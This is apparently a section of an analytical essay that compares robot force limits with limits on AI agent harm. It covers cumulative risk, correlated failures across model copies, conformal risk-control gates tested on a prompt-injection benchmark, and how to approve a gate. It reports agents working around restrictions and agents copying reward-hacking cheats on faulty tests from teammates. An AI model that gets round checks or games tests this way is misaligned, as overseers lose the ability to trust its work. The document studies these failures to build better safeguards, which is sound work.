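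Surrogates are less useful for measuring harm to privacy and reputation because they can't show how it affects a person, just as a pig's foot can't show pain. Researchers can fill a mailbox with invented medical records and count how many an agent leaks, but the count doesn't measure how much real patients would mind. For reputation, researchers could show volunteers a mistaken email and ask how much they would still trust the sender. Before a committee could base a limit on those ratings, researchers would have to compare them with what happened after real mistakes.

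## Whether limits on single actions bound the total harm

Even when harm is easy to measure, a cap on each action limits the total only if something also limits the number of harmful actions. An agent with a $10 limit per action could waste $8 on each of a hundred purchases without ever exceeding the limit, and its user would lose $800.

### Repeated contact with a robot

The robot standards have the same gap. An engineer checks the force and pressure of each contact against the limits, and the result is the same whether the contact happens once a year or fifty times a shift.

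The rules deal with frequency separately, by requiring designers to make contact rare. DGUV says designers must keep contact between person and robot to a minimum and, where they cannot entirely prevent clamping, should limit it to the arms and hands. Muttray and colleagues likewise describe clamping as an unwanted event, not a permitted, frequent part of a job.

Their own results suggest that repetition matters. About a quarter of the measurements in Mainz belonged to the first round, so if repetition made no difference, about four of the 16 bruises should have appeared then, but none did. In eight cases, the press just before the bruise appeared was weaker than an earlier press on the same spot. The evidence is limited, because the bruises occurred in only ten people and some may have taken time to show. One followed a first press that was much too hard because the woman had pushed the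 button late.

However, the volunteers' pain thresholds hardly changed. They rose by 1.5% from the first round to the second and by 1.7% from the second to the third, which may be due to chance. If damage was building up, it did not make people feel pain any sooner. A committee that measured pain at the third press would have set almost the same limit as at the first, even though bruises had begun to appear.

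Three presses, usually spread over two days, are little evidence of how a worker would be affected by a robot that nudges them fifty times a shift. Nelson Shea's question about when repeated contact becomes unacceptable is therefore still unanswered.

### A thousand small chances

An AI agent's actions cannot be rare, because acting often is what makes it useful. If each action has a chance p of doing harm, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harm in n actions is

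1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 10% after 100 actions, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. An agent that takes 200 actions a day reaches 1,000 in five days. To keep the chance of any harm in 1,000 actions at 1%, the chance per action would have to be about 0.001%, a hundred times lower.

This affects all three kinds of gate. A volunteer in a tolerance study who accepts a $10 loss from one mistake might not accept the same loss from the twentieth mistake that month.

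Expected harm is the easiest to add up, because the expected harm of 1,000 actions is the sum of their separate expected harms, whether or not the actions are independent. But the review-cost rule does not limit that sum. If a check costs $3, the rule allows 1,000 actions with an expected harm of $2 each to run unreviewed. The total expected loss of $2,000 is less than the $3,000 the checks would cost, but the user may not be able to afford to lose $2,000.

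When a gate sorts actions by kind, its misses add up over many actions. The classifier in Claude Code blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If an agent proposed 20 dangerous commands and the classifier's mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be about 90%.

### Failures that come together

The 63% figure holds only if the copies are independent, and copies of one model are unlikely to be. They had the same training, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

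Suppose 1,000 people each run a copy of the same agent, and each copy pays one invoice a day with a 0.1% chance of a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, they average one a day, and seven or more occur on fewer than one day in 10,000. If the mistakes instead all come from a confusing invoice format that reaches every copy on the same day, once in 1,000 days, the average is still one a day, but all 1,000 copies make a mistake on that day and none do on the other 999.

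Each user faces the same risk in both cases, but a bank or insurer that has to cover everyone's losses faces a different risk in each. It could not tell the two cases apart from a harm limit per action or an estimate of expected harm per action.

In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often two copies of an agent both violate a sandbox's policy. The first copy worked on a task for up to seven steps, and the second, with no memory of those steps, continued from the files the first left. Both copies violated the policy in four times as many runs as would be expected if their violations were independent. This is probably partly because both copies worked on the same task, and some tasks are riskier than others.

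This result suggests that using one copy to check another will catch fewer dangerous actions than it would if the two failed independently. If each copy misses 1% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.01%. If they miss together four times as often as that, both will miss 0.04%, which is still far less than the 1% that one copy misses alone.

### Conformal risk control

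Harm that accumulates over many actions can be limited per episode, meaning one complete run of an agent on a task. The designer then needs a gate setting that keeps the rate of harmful episodes below a chosen level. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for finding such a setting from recorded episodes. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI agents.

In this design, a program gives each action the agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 1. A gate ends the episode before the first action whose score is above a threshold, and hands over to a person or a sandbox. Raising the threshold lets episodes run longer, so it can increase the harm allowed but can't reduce it.

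To choose the threshold, the designer records a number of episodes without a gate. For each possible threshold, the designer works out where the gate would have ended each episode and counts the episodes in which harm had already occurred by then. The method picks the highest threshold for which

(harmful episodes + 1) / (recorded episodes + 1) ≤ permitted rate

The table shows an invented example with 99 recorded episodes and a permitted rate of 5%.

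| Threshold | Episodes with harm before the gate acts | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 8% |
| 1.0 (the gate never acts) | 13 | 14% |

The designer would set the threshold at 0.6.

The extra 1 in the formula counts the next episode as harmful. This keeps the chance that the next episode does harm to at most 5%, provided that each of the 100 episodes (the 99 recorded ones and the next one) is equally likely to be the new one. Whichever episode is new, the method never picks a threshold above the highest one at which no more than five of the 100 do harm, because it has already counted the new episode as harmful. So at most five of the 100 would do harm if they were the new one.

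No expert has to guess a probability, and the actions within an episode may depend on one another in any way. The guarantee does rest on several assumptions, though:

- New episodes must come from the same mix of tasks, users and attacks as the recorded ones, with the same model. Statisticians call this exchangeability.
- The designer must fix the scoring program and the definition of harm before using the recorded episodes to choose a threshold.
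- Harm must stay on the record once it has happened, even if someone later repairs it.
- The gate must not influence the agent before it ends the episode. If it gave warnings or let the agent try again, the recorded episodes would no longer show what the agent would do.

A new model can break the exchangeability assumption. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model behind an agent, the new one reproduced none of 99 recorded episodes. A company that updates its agent would therefore need to record new episodes and choose the threshold again.

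The guarantee also applies to an average, so a particular batch of episodes can exceed 5%, and harm could be concentrated among one group of users while the overall rate stays low. Guaranteeing a low rate also takes a lot of data. A permitted rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 recorded episodes, and with exactly 999, the chosen threshold must not allow harm in any of them. A rate of one in a million would require almost a million episodes.

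### What to count

The method limits whatever quantity the designer gives it, so a poor choice of quantity makes the guarantee nearly worthless. Yu and colleagues prove this for harm per action. Suppose every episode has 20 actions, and in 40% of episodes the last action does harm. One action in 20 is harmful in those episodes and none in the rest, so the average harm rate is 2% per action. A gate could let every action run and stay within a 5% limit on that rate, even though 40% of episodes end in harm. Longer episodes would lower the rate further without reducing the share that end in harm.

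Checking actions one at a time can also miss the dangerous combinations that Huang and Zhou mention. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an agent reads a private certificate, copies a detail from it into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the organisation. Each step might look acceptable alone, but together the steps leak the detail.

G-CARB therefore keeps a tally, called a harm ledger, of everything the agent has done in the episode. The tally has five categories: leaks of private data, financial actions, irreversible actions, messages to other people, and security events. An episode counts as harmful once a harmful event occurs in any category, and it stays harmful whatever the agent does next.

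A second proof shows that a gate without information about earlier steps may have to stop many harmless episodes in order to limit leaks. Suppose 20% of episodes would end in a leak, and the gate cannot tell them from the harmless ones. To limit leaks to 5% of episodes, it must prevent at least three quarters of them, so it must also stop at least three quarters of the harmless episodes. For this reason, G-CARB gives the scoring program the earlier records that appear connected to the proposed action, such as the certificate and the note.

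Yu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does an ordinary task while planted text tries to redirect it. They recorded 984 episodes with each of two small models. They split the episodes in half at random 200 times, choosing the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The table shows the share of episodes with harm when the permitted rate was 5%.

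| Model | No gate | Gate set by harm per action | G-CARB, set by harm per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 13.3% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.5% | 15.4% | 4.1% |

The gate set by harm per action met its target, with average rates of 2.7% and 3.4% per action, but for Qwen2.5 it did not reduce harm compared with having no gate. The comparison with G-CARB is not perfectly fair, because G-CARB's input included some of the earlier actions, while this gate scored each action without them. The proof does not depend on this difference.

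G-CARB achieved its low harm rates at a high price. It ended about 52% of Qwen2.5's episodes early and 99% of Qwen3's.

Carefully selecting earlier records made no clear difference on AgentDojo either. A gate that gave the scoring program the same number of records, chosen at random, did about as well. With the random gate, Qwen2.5 completed about 17% of its tasks at the 5% limit, compared with 44% without a gate. The likely reason is that the scoring program raises its score for any private record it receives, even one unrelated to the proposed action. Giving it fewer records therefore prevents some false alarms.

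The selection did help in a test the researchers built to resemble the certificate example, with 80 leaks and 240 similar-looking harmless episodes. At a permitted rate of 10%, every gate stopped all the leaks. G-CARB stopped none of the harmless episodes, while a gate that used the full history stopped a third of them. Gates that used a random selection, or only the proposed action, stopped two thirds. When the researchers removed all the visible links between records, G-CARB stopped no leaks.

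The guarantee covers only harm that the tally counts, and nobody has checked the tally against human judgement. The tally also records whether harm occurred, but not how much.

### Approving a gate by limits declared in advance

A company that wants to change its gate has to predict how the new one will perform. Zhao and colleagues studied this with a programming agent in a sandbox, where harm meant carrying out an action that violated a stated policy. Before seeing the results, they decided to approve a gate only if, at 95% confidence, harm occurred in at most 25% of episodes and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks.

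Because the test requires 95% confidence, the observed harm rate must be below 25%. If a company tests a gate on 100 episodes, the gate passes only if harm occurs in at most 17, because with 18 the true rate could still plausibly be above 25%. With 1,000 episodes, the maximum is about 227. The minimum success rate rules out gates that prevent harm by stopping almost everything. A harm rate of 25% would be far too high for most real work, but the same test works with a lower limit.

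The researchers applied the rule to two gates that refuse a risky action and then let the agent continue. Their 7,200 recorded episodes were all run without a gate, so they could not see what an agent does after a refusal. From these episodes they could only narrow the harm rate to between 24% and 35% for one gate and between 10% and 45% for the other, which was not enough to approve or reject either gate.

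The researchers had also saved the state of the sandbox before every high-scoring action. They restarted the agent from these points, had the gate refuse the action, and watched what followed. Finally, they ran both gates live to check the predictions.

| | Milder gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with at least one refusal | 14% | 41% |
| Harm with no gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Predicted harm if every refusal ended the episode | 24.5% | 10.0% |
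| Predicted harm from the restarted episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision under the rule | Reject | Approve |

The restarted episodes led to the same decisions as the live runs and took about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to decide both cases.

A company that assumed the agent would do no harm after a gate blocked an action would have expected 24.5% harm from the milder gate and wrongly approved it. The agent went on to do harm in roughly four in ten of the episodes where the outcome depended on what happened after the block.

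The result also depends on records of when each harm occurred. In a related test of a gate that ends the episode, the researchers could use these times to show that harm was at most 6.4%. Without the times, they could show only that it was at most 15.9%, because some of the harm might have occurred before the gate acted.

Telling the agent about the gate also changed its behaviour: it gave up in 181 of 400 episodes, more than expected from the earlier records. So if a company tests a gate in secret and then announces it, the results may change.

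### An actor that may try another route

When a controller caps a robot arm's force, the arm slows down or stops. An AI agent that meets a restriction may instead look for another way to finish its task, as Claude did when it could not upload a report to an internal drive.

Zhao and colleagues describe the agents in their tests as honest, and much of the harm after a refusal may have come from agents carrying on with the job. But agents sometimes work around restrictions. Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended model actions, which also covers the false police tip, found that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

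Agents can also pick up such behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The agents could report the fault or submit correct code that failed, but their instructions forbade them to cheat by writing code just to pass the test.

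Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could see their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A designer who tested the agent alone would have greatly underestimated how often it would cheat in a team.

In one experiment, blocking cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that other agents can still learn the method from a rejected cheat. This implies that a gate shared by several agents should not show them the actions it has blocked.

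Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% cheated after the same number of rounds.

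The results varied widely between models. The figures for agents working alone, in teams and in networks come from one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

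The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In the networks, the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. So it is unclear how far such behaviour would spread among agents that pay bills or answer email. But the results cast doubt on any estimate of total harm that assumes each agent's chance of failure stays fixed.

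### Budgets and enforcement outside the model

Supporters of numerical limits can reply that a robot's cap works because it does not depend on what the robot is programmed to do, and that designers can build some limits for agents the same way.

The robot rules already distinguish between limits that a designer may rely on and mere settings. According to DGUV, an engineer measuring contact forces may rely on a cap on force or speed only if it is a designated safety function, which must meet a set standard of reliability. The engineer must switch off any other cap for the measurement or assume the worst case, such as the robot's highest possible speed.

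By that standard, an instruction to an AI agent would not count as a limit. All of Vaid's agents were instructed not to cheat. A spending limit that a bank enforces is closer to a safety function, because the bank declines payments over the limit whatever the agent has concluded about its instructions.

An outside limit can also apply to a total. If an agent may spend up to $10 per purchase and makes 1,000 purchases, it could waste $10,000. If its only way to pay is a prepaid card with $50 on it, it can waste at most $50, however it divides up the spending and whether or not its mistakes are independent. A company that runs 1,000 copies, each with its own such card, could still lose $50,000, so it would also need a budget for all the copies together.

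Outside enforcement can also make actions easier to undo. A storage service might keep every deleted file for 30 days and give the agent no way to empty the bin. The agent could then repeatedly delete the wrong folder without permanent loss, as long as someone noticed each mistake within 30 days.

A fixed budget holds in every episode, but only for things that someone can count as they happen, such as dollars, messages or deleted files. A tally like G-CARB's can include a leak of private data, which has no natural unit, but its guarantee covers only the average over many episodes.

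Both can stop an agent at a bad moment. For example, an agent might cancel a user's flight and then reach its budget limit before it can book the new one. The verified robot shield avoids the equivalent problem by allowing a movement only if it has already planned a safe stop. Similarly, a gate for an AI agent could check that enough money remains for the new ticket before it allows the cancellation. Yu and colleagues did not study what happens after their gate hands an unfinished task to a person.

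A robot arm injures people mainly through contact, so a cap on force and pressure covers most of the harm it can do to them. But an AI agent with a payment card, an email account and access to a disk can do harm through each of them, and a $50 limit on the card does not prevent it from sending a landlord the wrong email.
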